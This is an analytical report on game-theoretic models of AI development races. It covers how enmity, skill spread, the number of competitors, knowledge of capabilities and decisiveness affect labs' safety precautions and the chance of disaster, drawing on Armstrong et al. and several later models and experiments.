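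Armstrong and colleagues find the overall risk by averaging over the winner's possible capabilities. The best of *n* teams has an average capability of *n*μ/(*n* + 1). If μ is less than *m*, the winner's average safety level is this average capability divided by *m*.

### When every team knows every capability

With full information, the result depends on Δ, the gap in capability between the best team and the second best. Suppose the leader chooses a safety level *s*. To overtake it, the second team has to choose a level below *s* − Δ, so it can expect a utility of at most *s* − Δ from winning. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. It gains by overtaking only if

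*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, or *es* > Δ

The leader can therefore raise its safety level to Δ/*e* before the second team has a reason to overtake it, so a larger lead allows more caution. If Δ is at least as large as *e*, the leader can take full precautions.

The average gap between the top two teams is μ/(*n* + 1). If μ is no larger than *e*, dividing this average by *e* gives the leader's average safety level. For larger μ, the formula needs an extra term because some gaps exceed *e* and a safety level cannot exceed 1.

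| What teams know | Winner's safety level, up to 1 | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(*en*) | 1 − μ/(*en*), or 0 if μ ≥ *en* |
| Only their own | *x*/*m*, with *m* = *en* − *e* + 1 | 1 − *n*μ/((*n* + 1)*m*) if μ < *m*; otherwise *m*^*n*/((*n* + 1)μ^*n*) |
| Everyone's | Δ/*e* | 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if μ < *e*; otherwise add (μ − *e*)^(*n* + 1)/(*e*(*n* + 1)μ^*n*) |

### Less safe equilibria

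Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss the following complication in the full-information case. In an equilibrium, the leader must also have no reason to become more careful. This is true only if the second team is so close behind that any extra precaution would make the leader lose the race. If the leader wins ties, the second team's safety level must therefore be exactly *s* − Δ.

That can happen at many values of *s*. The lowest is Δ, when the second team takes no precautions. The highest is Δ/*e* or 1, whichever is lower, because above Δ/*e* the second team would overtake. These values are equal if *e* is 1, but if *e* is below 1, every level between them is an equilibrium, and the paper reports the safest.

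Suppose *e* is 0.5 and the gap is 0.3. At the safest equilibrium, the leader chooses a precaution level of 0.6 and the second team 0.3, and the chance of a disaster is 40 percent. At the least safe, the leader chooses 0.3 and the second team 0, and the chance is 70 percent. In both cases, the second team cannot gain by changing its choice, and the leader would lose the race if it took any more precautions. Averaged over all possible gaps, with two teams and μ = 1, the risk is 42 percent at the safest equilibria. At the least safe it is 67 percent, the same as with full enmity.

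There is good reason to expect the safest one, because in all the others the second team has chosen a safety level so low that it would regret winning, and it could choose a slightly higher level without ever being worse off. But a team has to reason this through and trust its rival to do the same. Similarly, in the earlier table of careful and careless projects, lower enmity made a safe outcome possible but did not guarantee it.

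### Skill and enmity

The next table gives the chance of a disaster with two teams, using the safest equilibrium when everyone's capability is public.

| Enmity | μ | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

At full enmity, the exact risks are 1/2, 2/3 and 2/3 when μ is 1, and 0, 1/3 and 5/12 when μ is 2. Teams that know nothing are the safest in every row because of how close they believe the race is.

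A higher μ reduces the risk because a team gains less by skimping on safety. If skill varies widely, a small cut in safety is unlikely to change who wins. If μ is close to zero, nearly every team can win by taking slightly fewer precautions than the others, and the only equilibrium is to take almost none.

Lower enmity reduces the risk because a team loses less by coming second. When teams know nobody's capability, or everybody's, μ and *e* affect the risk only through the ratio μ/*e*. Halving enmity therefore reduces the risk as much as doubling μ, which is why 42 percent appears twice in the last column.

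When each team knows only its own capability, reducing enmity lowers the risk much less. With two teams and μ = 1, the risk is 67 percent at full enmity, 56 percent at an enmity of 0.5, and 34 percent at an enmity of 0.01. Armstrong and colleagues give the formula but do not discuss this result. Teams that hardly mind losing still take this much risk because a team that took full precautions on its own would lose even to a much weaker team that took few. Each team therefore cuts corners partly to keep a less careful one from winning. If enmity is exactly zero, no team gains anything by winning, so it is again an equilibrium for all teams to take full precautions.

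### The number of teams

Adding teams usually increases the danger. If enmity is 0.5 and μ is 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0 to 60 percent when teams don't know any team's capability, and from 42 to 67 percent when they know every team's.

The reasons differ between the two cases. In the first, a team gains the same amount from a small cut in safety however many teams there are, but its expected harm falls as rivals are added, because it suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, and it wins less often against more rivals. In the second, as Bova and colleagues explain, more teams usually means a smaller gap between the best two. On average the gap is a third of the range of skill with two teams and a sixth with five, so the leader can take fewer precautions without falling behind.

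When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can raise or lower the risk. With enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 percent if μ is 1, but lowers it from about 2.1 to 0.5 percent if μ is 6. The risk is the same for two teams and five when μ is about 3.8.

The calculation for μ = 6 shows why. With two teams, a team cuts corners only if its capability is below 1.5. The more capable team wins, so a disaster is possible only if both are below 1.5, and the chance of that is (1/4)², or 1 in 16. In those cases the average chance of a disaster is 1 in 3, which gives 1 in 48 overall. With five teams, competition is stiffer and a team cuts corners if its capability is below 3. But the chance that all five are below 3 is only (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, and the average chance of a disaster in those cases is 1 in 6, which gives 1 in 192 overall. Each team is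 more likely to cut corners when there are five, but the winner is half as likely to have done so.

This advantage disappears if teams keep joining, because each new team raises the capability level below which teams cut corners. With the same enmity and μ, the risk is lowest with five teams. It rises to about 8 percent with eleven and 46 percent with twenty.

### What the authors recommend

Armstrong and colleagues suggest trying to change all three parameters. They think technology mostly determines μ, so the best one can do is steer research towards approaches in which taking risks gains a team little. To reduce enmity, they suggest building trust between nations and groups, sharing technologies and discoveries, agreeing on common aims, and merging into joint projects, which also reduces the number of teams. They see a case for splitting teams only in very specific situations, and even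 then the new teams would somehow have to forget what they knew about each other's capabilities.

The advice on methods is sound but hard to follow. Someone has to work out early in the race which approaches give careless teams an advantage, and a team that finds a dangerous shortcut has a strong incentive to use it. A higher μ also needs to apply to every team. If only one team switches to a method in which precautions cause little delay, the switch affects that team's position more than the race as a whole.

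The effect of a merger depends on which teams merge. Suppose that three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, that all of them know these values, and that enmity is 1. The leader's safety level is then 0.2. If the top two merge and keep a capability of 0.9, the gap to the nearest rival grows to 0.5, and so does the safety level. If the bottom two merge and pool their skills to reach 0.8, the gap shrinks to 0.1, and the race becomes more dangerous even though it has fewer teams. Armstrong and colleagues treat a merger simply as a reduction in *n*, so they don't account for which teams merge.

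A promise to share the winnings could also reduce enmity. Bova and colleagues add a windfall clause to the model, under which the winner gives part of its profits to good causes. Losing is then less bad, because the losers also value these causes. If enmity is 0.5, the winner gives away half of its profits, and each team values donated profits 60 percent as much as profits it keeps, the clause reduces the effective enmity to about 0.31. If the gap between the top two teams is 0.3 and everyone knows it, the leader's safety level rises from 0.6 to 0.96. The leader keeps less of the prize, but its expected utility still rises from 0.6 to about 0.77. The clause only works if the winner keeps its promise after building a very powerful AI, when the promise may be difficult to enforce.

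Armstrong and colleagues also suggest that teams with enough trust could agree to take more precautions than they would at equilibrium. In the earlier example, where neither team knows anyone's capability, an agreement to take full precautions would raise each team's expected utility from 0.25 to 0.5. A team could gain at most about 0.04 by breaking the agreement, so even a small penalty would deter violations if others could detect them. (These figures follow from the model but do not appear in the paper.) Violations of real agreements would be much harder to detect, but it is encouraging that the gain from cheating is small compared with what both teams gain from the agreement.

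A static model also leaves out a team's ability to punish a rival's cheating by speeding up later. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can see each other's progress and change speed at any time. If the shared danger is low, both may race forever, but if it is high enough, endless racing is no longer an equilibrium. Their firms can respond to a rival's pause by pausing too, which the teams in the 2013 model cannot do.

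When Armstrong and colleagues published the model in a journal in 2016, they added a final sentence to the abstract, saying that the results would point to ways of making AI safer if they also held in more realistic models.

### The number of labs in two models from 2026

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the number of competitors with a more detailed model. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Faster research brings the lab to its goal sooner but leaves less time for safety research. A disaster at any lab ruins all of them, whereas in the 2013 model only the winner can cause one.

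An extra lab makes the others hurry because each lab then treats a smaller share of the total danger as its own problem and has one more rival to win business from. Gan measures this effect by the smallest reduction in cumulative hazard, the danger added up over the whole period, for which a lab would accept a month's delay. That reduction is 0.050 with two labs, 0.083 with three and 0.106 with four. Under a common rule that slowed all labs together, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough.

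The table compares the chance of a disaster in the two models. The figures for the 2013 model assume full enmity, μ = 1, and public capabilities.

| Teams or labs | Armstrong and colleagues | Gan |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 53% |
| 3 | 75% | 75% |
| 4 | 80% | 81% |
| 5 | 83% | 81% |

The models' agreement at three labs is not evidence for either one, because Gan took the 75 percent figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model so that three racing labs would produce it. The value of μ is also a free choice. One can instead compare the effect of changing the number of labs. In Gan's model, the step from three labs to two matters most, because it cuts the share of computing power that labs spend on capability research from 50 percent to 11 percent. A fifth lab makes no difference, because four labs already spend the maximum of 95 percent.

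These figures assume that the total danger at a given pace does not depend on the number of labs. Gan also tries assuming that each lab adds its own fixed amount of danger. The prize then gives each lab the strongest incentive to hurry when there are three labs. With more than three, the incentive weakens, so labs may slow down as others join. The overall risk still rises with the number of labs in the cases Gan calculates, which range from one to five labs, because a disaster can start in more places. In the exception in the 2013 model, by contrast, extra teams can reduce the overall risk by making it more likely that the winner is skilled enough to be careful.

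*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more firms make the race more dangerous. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total, they put more of it into speed, and the first AGI comes earlier and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. In Gan's experiment, by contrast, each new lab adds its own computing power to the industry's total.

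An abstract of an earlier version of *Existential Risk and the AGI Race* (Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026) describes two opposing effects of extra rivals. Each firm has fewer resources and less influence over who wins, which weakens its reason to race. But a firm's hurrying adds danger only if that firm wins, which is less likely with more rivals, so the firm also has less reason to hold back. Only the second effect appears in the no-information case of the 2013 model, where the gain from a small cut in safety is the same for any number of teams. That case may therefore exaggerate how much an extra team adds to the danger.

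Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains, in an account by the University of Chicago's school of public policy (UChicago Harris, 2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Teams in the 2013 model cannot face a prize they expect to harm them, because the lowest possible score is 0, for a disaster, so winning never has a negative value.

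Giving firms more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the same critical number of firms, it can also make AGI safer, because firms have room to spend on both speed and safety, but above that number it makes AGI more dangerous. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. This agrees with the 2013 advice to merge teams, but it implies that restricting computing power after the mergers could make AGI less safe.

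A new entrant can also help if it is careful enough. UChicago Harris reports that a safety-first government project could lead private firms to be more cautious, and that a firm's credible promise to slow down could have the same effect. The 2013 model supports this, though Armstrong and colleagues do not calculate it. If two teams compete with *e* = 1 and μ = 1, neither knows its own or the other's capability, and one publicly commits to full precautions, the other's best reply is a safety level of 0.82, up from 0.5 in the ordinary equilibrium. The chance of a disaster falls from 50 to 12 percent. The careful team wins only a third of the time, but its expected utility rises from 0.25 to 0.33.

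Gan finds that restraint by one lab reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of three labs slows to the pace set by the common rule, the other two reduce their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of a disaster falls from 75 to 57 percent, compared with 6 percent under the common rule. The careful lab has little effect on the total risk because either of the other two can still cause a disaster, whichever lab wins the prize.

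## Why knowing more about rivals can raise the risk

In the 2013 model, teams are most careful when they don't know any team's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues did not expect this result, and they call it an example of an information hazard.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or help someone to cause it. The paper lists ways in which knowledge can hurt people, but does not weigh them against its benefits. The type closest to the race result is the unveiling hazard, in which an arrangement works only while people share a veil of ignorance. For example, selfish people join an insurance scheme because they don't know who will need it. If everyone could see who was going to fall ill, the healthy would leave and the scheme would collapse, even though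 everyone had the same information. Similarly, a team that doesn't know whether it is weak or strong will take moderate care, but would give up that care if it learned that it was weak.

### What changes when teams learn their capabilities

Suppose two teams have *e* = 1 and μ = 1. If they know nothing about either team's capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5. If each learns its own capability, it chooses a safety level of half that capability, so a team with a capability of 0.2 chooses 0.1. A weak team has little to lose by choosing a low safety level, because that choice can hurt it only if it wins, and it seldom does.

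Strong teams don't make up for this by taking more care. Even a team with the highest possible capability, 1, chooses a safety level of 0.5. Weak teams have raised their scores by cutting corners, so scores range only from 0 to 0.5, although capabilities range from 0 to 1. This packs a strong team's possible rivals twice as closely, so if it took more care, it would fall behind twice as many of them. The same result holds for other values of *e*, μ and *n*. The strongest possible team chooses μ/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, which is never higher than the level for ignorant teams, μ/(*en*), as long as enmity is at most 1. Learning its own capability therefore never makes a team in this model more careful, however skilled it is.

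In the same example, public knowledge makes a leader more careful than an ignorant team when its lead is more than 0.5, but the gap is that large in only a quarter of races. In the rest, the leader knows its rival is close behind and takes less care. Over all races, the leader's average safety level is a third, compared with a half for ignorant teams.

### Private and public knowledge compared

According to the abstract of the 2013 paper, the danger increases the more teams know about each other and about themselves. The risk is indeed at least as high when teams know only about themselves, or about every team, as when they know nothing. But it can fall when teams that know only about themselves also learn about each other, as the formulas for two teams show.

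| μ | None, *e* = 0.5 | Private, *e* = 0.5 | Public, *e* = 0.5 | None, *e* = 1 | Private, *e* = 1 | Public, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 5/3 | 0% | 27% | 27% | 17% | 44% | 48% |
| 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% | 0% | 5% | 19% |
| 10 | 0% | 0.8% | 5% | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |

Private knowledge is much safer than public knowledge when μ is high. With private knowledge, only weak teams then take risks, and since the most capable team wins, the winner takes risks only if every team is weak. The chance that any one team falls below a fixed level of skill is proportional to 1/μ, so the chance that all *n* do is proportional to 1/μ^*n*. With public knowledge, the leader takes risks whenever the second team is close behind, and the chance of that falls only in proportion to 1/μ. When μ doubles from 5 to 10, the risk with two teams falls to a quarter of its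 earlier level if knowledge is private and to about half if it is public. With five teams, it would fall to 1/32 if knowledge is private and still to about half if it is public.

At low μ and an enmity of 0.5, private knowledge is instead riskier than public knowledge. When μ is 0.5, the risk is 1/2 with no knowledge, 7/9 with private knowledge and 2/3 with public knowledge. With public knowledge, a second team that knows it is behind and doesn't much mind losing will let the leader win, so the leader can take some precautions. With private knowledge, each team can't see its rival's capability and still has to guard against a weak and careless one. The risks with private and public knowledge are equal, at 27 percent, when μ is 5/3.

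Armstrong and colleagues mention this exception in the body of their paper, but they write that private knowledge is safer when enmity is at its maximum. That is true only if μ is above 1. At maximum enmity and any lower μ, the two risks are equal for any number of teams.

The exception also depends on which equilibrium the teams reach. The table's figures for public knowledge are for the safest equilibrium. With *e* and μ both at 0.5, the risk is 67 percent at that equilibrium but 83 percent at the least safe one, where private knowledge would be safer than public knowledge.

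### Does the result favour secrecy?

The finding that knowing more about rivals can raise the risk supports secrecy less than it first seems. A company that hides its results from rivals still knows them itself, so secrecy produces private knowledge rather than the much safer situation in which companies don't know even their own results. To reach that situation, companies would have to stop measuring their own systems, but they need those measurements to find out whether the systems are dangerous.

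Teams would also have a reason to break such a rule. With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 1, each ignorant team has an expected utility of 0.25. If one secretly measures its own capability while its rival keeps to a safety level of 0.5, its expected utility rises to 0.27. If the rival has measured itself too, and follows the rule for private knowledge, a team gets 0.17 by measuring itself and only 0.14 by remaining ignorant. Each team therefore does better by finding out, and both end up with 0.17 instead of 0.25. (The paper doesn't calculate these figures, but they follow from its model.)

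Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone can do much to control what teams know, but they suggest encouraging teams to share more when μ and enmity are both low, and to keep their knowledge secret when either is higher. They add in a footnote that secrecy can get in the way of building trust and so make agreements harder to reach. This is a serious objection, because teams most need an agreement when enmity is high, and a team that hides its work can easily cheat on one.

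Secrecy also has drawbacks outside the model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that racing encourages secrecy, which makes robust public debate about the risks harder. Bostrom notes that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may conclude that the idea is valuable.

### Races with some luck in them

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped this assumption and kept most of the rest. Two states draw their capabilities and choose their safety levels as before, but a higher score only improves a state's chance of winning. If the scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

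e^(*dk*₁) / (e^(*dk*₁) + e^(*dk*₂))

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity, and *d* is what they call decisiveness. (They write it as *m*, which already has another meaning here.) A state that scores 0.2 more than its rival wins 55 percent of the time if *d* is 1, 73 percent if *d* is 5 and 98 percent if *d* is 20. As *d* grows without limit, the race becomes the one in the 2013 model.

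Luck makes the biggest difference to rivals that know they are level. Without it, they cut their precautions to nothing, because the slightest cut wins the race. With luck, a small cut of ε raises a state's chance of winning by only *d*ε/4. Winning is worth *es* more than losing, but the extra danger lowers the state's expected payoff by ε/2, since it wins half the time. Setting the gain equal to this loss gives a safety level of 2/(*ed*), up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, two level rivals choose 0.1 if *d* is 20, 0.4 if it is 5, and full precautions if it is 2 or less.

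A state that knows only its own capability responds less to luck. Its rival's capability could be anywhere between 0 and μ, so a small cut in safety was unlikely to change the winner even without luck. As luck matters more, safety therefore improves faster under public knowledge than under private knowledge. In the main example, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *d* is below about 6. At that value, a state that scores 0.2 more than its rival wins 77 percent of the time. Having no knowledge is still at least as safe as having private knowledge at every level of luck.

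Their model also helps with the problem of multiple equilibria, because when knowledge is public it has only one equilibrium for any given capabilities and amount of luck. As the amount of luck falls to zero, that equilibrium approaches the safest one in the 2013 model, which is a good reason to trust the lower figures for public knowledge in the table.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical races. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States knew it was narrowly behind and hurried its own satellite programme. One launch failed in December and another succeeded in January. In the missile race, by contrast, the Soviet Union boasted without showing its missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed it was far ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that honest disclosure might have prevented a dangerous build-up.

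The missile case is a weaker example of fear based on ignorance than it looks, because most of the build-up came after the Americans knew the truth. By the paper's own figures, the United States learned in 1961 that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and it had more than 1,000 by 1965. The atomic bomb is a better example, since Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

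It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in new fields and to rise as researchers learn what works. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, but by 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately when it would have one. AI companies now know much more than they did in 2013 about how to improve their systems. But Anthropic caught up with OpenAI about a year after OpenAI's progress sped up, which suggests that an early lead has little effect yet on who wins. If an intelligence explosion made small leads decisive, publishing who was ahead would become more dangerous when the stakes were highest.

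### Rivals that can see and respond

Both models concern knowledge of how *able* a rival is. Their teams choose only once, so they cannot use knowledge of how a rival is *behaving*. That knowledge matters in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where Fudenberg and Koh let firms respond to each other.

Each firm develops its AI at a speed between 0 and 1. A safe level of capability, which depends on things like alignment research, rises at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1. While the more advanced firm is above the safe level, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any moment. Full-speed development raises a firm's own profits at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by both developing at the safe speed *g*.

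To study secrecy, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm releases its newest model after a fixed lag of *L* years and keeps it hidden until then. A firm that has been pacing itself can then race in secret and gain a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival can react. Even if the rival then races too, both move at the same speed, so the first firm keeps its lead. A longer lag makes racing in secret more tempting.

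Whether the temptation matters depends on how dangerous racing is. Suppose, for simplicity, that the yearly rate of disaster is the same no matter how far the leader is above the safe level. If this rate is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), firms cannot sustain pacing even with a very short lag, because the extra profit from racing outweighs the danger. If it is at least (1 − *g*)α, they can sustain pacing with any lag. If it is between these two values, they can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough.

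The figures below apply the paper's formula to invented values. Safety advances at half of full speed, α is 20 percent a year, β is 10 percent, and firms discount future profits at 30 percent a year.

| Yearly rate of disaster while racing | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | None |
| 5.5% | 5 months |
| 6% | 10.5 months |
| 7.5% | 2.7 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | Any |

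Shorter lags make restraint possible but do not guarantee it. With any hidden period, racing together is also an equilibrium, so firms that could hold back may still race. The model also assumes that everyone agrees on where the safe level is. Real companies disagree about this, and a company could sincerely believe it was still below that level when its rival thought the company had exceeded it.

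An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), shows that more transparency can sometimes backfire even when firms can respond to each other. In its model, firms can stop developing but can never start again. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and the danger eventually outweighs the gain from going further, every equilibrium ends the race by a definite point. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, both may race until disaster, because a firm that stops first falls behind and remains exposed to the danger until its rival notices and stops too.

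When each firm suspects that the other might never stop, faster news means a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so both may be unwilling to stop first. With moderate trust, a small improvement in monitoring can eliminate an equilibrium in which both firms stop early, and that equilibrium returns only when detection becomes fast enough. A small improvement could therefore be worse than none.

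### Publishing capability evaluations

Keeping test scores secret would achieve little for models already on the market, because rivals can buy access and run the tests themselves. Published results already show that the leading American companies are close together. But the companies don't know how good each other's unreleased models are, or how fast they are improving.

Fudenberg and Koh argue that an outside evaluator such as METR, working inside a company, could in effect shorten the lag by reporting progress before release. In the 2013 model, the same report might increase the danger by showing the leader that a rival was almost level. These effects come from different information. To sustain restraint, a firm needs to know promptly that its rival has broken the agreed pace, but not exactly how far ahead or behind that rival is.

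An evaluator could therefore report quickly whether each company was keeping to an agreed limit, but hold back detailed scores for unreleased models. Holding them back would also reduce a risk Bostrom describes, that merely showing something is possible helps others to achieve it. But governments and independent researchers need details to prepare for new dangers, and rivals left to guess may imagine a lead that doesn't exist, as the US Air Force did.

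The case for detailed publication is strongest when luck still plays a large part in the race, or when companies are far apart and a weak one might otherwise gamble, and it is weakest late in a close race. Reports on whether companies are keeping to a limit they have accepted are still valuable then, but without such a limit, companies would mainly learn from an evaluator's report how close their rivals were.

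## What the size of a lead does to safety choices

The closeness of a race matters to rivals partly because a leader can give up some of its lead for safety. In the 2013 model, when every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level at the safest equilibrium is its lead in capability divided by the level of enmity, or Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of a disaster is 80 percent. If enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4, and the chance falls to 60 percent.

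In both cases, the leader's safety level is 0.2 above the second team's, which is 0 at full enmity and 0.2 at an enmity of 0.5. How safe a leader can be without losing the race therefore depends on its rival's safety level as well as the size of its own lead.

If the second team stole enough research to halve the lead from 0.2 to 0.1, the chance of a disaster would rise from 80 to 90 percent at full enmity and from 60 to 80 percent at an enmity of 0.5. A close race is more dangerous because a team with a clear lead can be more careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues find the same pattern in their model, which includes luck.

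A project three months ahead of its rival can pause for safety work for at most three months before the rival catches up, however large the gap in capability. An intelligence explosion might turn those months into an enormous lead in capability, but human safety researchers would still have only three months to work. The project would get more done in that time if AI systems could do much of the safety research.

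### A race in more than one step

Armstrong and colleagues calculate only where the teams' gradual cuts in precautions end. Real teams can watch the gap and change course.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that the safe level of capability rises at a fixed speed, and work out what a leader should do if its rival is willing to pace itself. A leader exactly at the safe level should advance only as fast as that level rises, using its whole lead for safety while the follower catches up. A leader slightly above the safe level should pause. If the safe level rises at half of full speed, a leader that has overshot by three months of full-speed work has to wait six months. Beyond a certain overshoot, its best choice is to keep racing, perhaps for ever. A lead therefore helps only if the leader has not already gone too far past the safe level.

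*Racing to Ruin* has less to do with leads, because Fudenberg and Koh start both firms at the same point and have them advance at the same speed. A lead appears only when one firm stops for good and the other continues. Going further raises the remaining firm's profits, partly by taking market share from its rival. Under their formulas, it stops when the proportional gain no longer exceeds the rate of disaster. A firm that is already far ahead has little share left to take, so it stops sooner.

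The table applies the formulas to one of the paper's examples, in which the rate of disaster starts at 20 percent a year and rises exponentially. The chances of disaster are this report's calculations from the same formulas.

| Rival stops after | Leader stops after | Final lead | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 1.9 years | 1.9 years | 44% |
| 1 year | 2.3 years | 1.3 years | 54% |
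| 2 years | 2.8 years | 0.8 years | 64% |
| 3.5 years | 3.5 years | None | 78% |

A larger lead again goes with less danger, although firms in this model choose only when to stop and have no precautions to take. But for the lead to grow, one firm has to agree to fall behind. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh plot for values like these, neither firm does, and both continue for 3.5 years.

### Other things the 2013 model leaves out

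In the 2013 model, each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. In practice, the first precautions may slow a project only slightly and the last ones much more. If a safety level of *s* reduces speed by *s*² instead of *s*, full precautions still reduce it by 1, but half precautions reduce it by only 0.25. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level then rises from 0.2 to 0.45 at full enmity, and from 0.4 to 0.52 at an enmity of 0.5. If the first precautions slow a project the most, a small lead allows very little safety. With a speed reduction of √*s*, the same lead gives a safety level of only 0.04 at full enmity.

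Each team also keeps the capability it starts with. If capability can grow during the race, a leader might do better to extend its lead first and use it for safety later. At full enmity, a leader whose advantage would grow from 0.2 to 0.6 before its system became dangerous could choose three times as much safety by waiting. Waiting helps only if returns on cognitive reinvestment are high and rivals can't copy the leader's work. It also assumes that the leader will recognise the dangerous point and that the precautions don't need years of preparation. If the follower is catching up, the lead allows the most safety at the start.

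Finally, safety work in the model never helps a team build anything. When the paper came out, a reader objected that privacy breaches and accidents damage a company's reputation, and that carmakers fit air bags because customers want them. On this view, a useful product needs some safety anyway. Suppose precautions up to a level of 0.3 bring enough benefit to make up for the effort, and only those above it slow a team down. With a lead of 0.2, the leader can then reach a safety level of 0.5, whether enmity is 1 or 0.5, because even its most ruthless rival has no reason to go below 0.3.

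Another reader replied that organisations can protect their reputations by hiding accidents, as the Soviet Union tried to do at Chernobyl. The precautions customers pay for may also not be the ones that prevent a catastrophe. A chatbot that rarely leaks private data could still be dangerous in ways that no customer has had a chance to notice. The objection is a good reason to doubt that teams would ever cut their precautions to zero, but a much weaker reason to expect them to take enough of the right ones.

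### Who cuts corners

In the 2013 model, the team behind is at least as careless as the leader, and usually more so. Its carelessness does no direct harm because it loses the race, but the leader hurries because a careless follower could otherwise overtake it. The follower's choices also directly affect safety if luck can put a careless follower in front, or if any project, not just the winner, can cause a disaster.

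Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, study when states deploy a technology before learning how to reduce its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state uses the risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. They contrast this with races between bitter enemies.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race over many rounds, in which players need *W* steps to reach a prize *B*. In each round, a player chooses a SAFE move, which advances it one step at a small cost, or an UNSAFE move, which advances it *v* steps (*v* > 1) at no cost. Players also earn a little each round from intermediate products, but a player caught making an UNSAFE move earns nothing that round. A setback may also wipe out all of a player's gains. The probability of this is a maximum risk, *p*,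 multiplied by the share of the player's moves that were UNSAFE.

Some players always choose SAFE, some always choose UNSAFE, and some start with SAFE and then copy their rival's last move. In a simulated population of 100 players, those who do badly tend to imitate those who do well.

When the prize is much larger than the income from each round, the result depends on *v* and *p*. If *v* is 1.5 and *p* is 0.6, the average scores, in units of *B*/*W*, happen to be those in the earlier table of projects that were careful or cut corners. More generally, two SAFE players do better than two UNSAFE ones if

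*p* > 1 − 1/*v*

But SAFE play spreads only if it earns more against an even mix of the two, which requires

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*)

With *v* at 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, everyone would be better off playing SAFE, but UNSAFE play takes over.

Copying the rival's last move doesn't help in a short race. A player that starts SAFE against an UNSAFE rival falls half a step behind in the first round when *v* is 1.5. If it copies the rival from then on, the gap stays at half a step, and it loses the whole prize because even the smallest lead wins. In a very long race, where income from each round matters more than the prize, the safe and copying players do much better.

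Han and colleagues conclude that below the lower threshold, regulators should leave risk-taking alone, because two UNSAFE players earn more than two SAFE ones. This conclusion is reasonable for setbacks that cost companies their profits, but not for the disasters that Armstrong and colleagues had in mind, because Han and colleagues count only the players' own gains and losses. Even when they let a setback hurt other players, they leave out harm to people outside the race.

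The thresholds are also based on the assumption that everyone is equally likely to compete with everyone else. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) placed the players on networks. A regular grid made almost no difference, but UNSAFE play fell considerably when a few players had far more connections than the rest.

### People in the same race

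Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a similar game online for money, with each person running a company. A safe move advanced the company by one step and an unsafe move by 1.5, and unsafe moves also paid more in every round. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won 100 points, or the two split them if they tied. A winner could then lose everything, with a probability equal to the maximum risk multiplied by the share of its moves that were unsafe. The maximum risk was 10 percent for 98 participants, 60 percent for 105 and 90 percent for 138.

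The rules make a tiny lead very valuable. Over nine rounds, two players who always play safe expect 59 points each. If one of them instead makes a single unsafe move, that player wins by half a step and expects about 99 points, even when the maximum risk is 90 percent.

The results supported neither of the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered. Participants played unsafe about as often at a maximum risk of 90 percent as at 60 percent, and their general appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices. The researchers later added the 10 percent group. Their statistics and discussion indicate more unsafe play in that group, although one figure caption gives the opposite direction.

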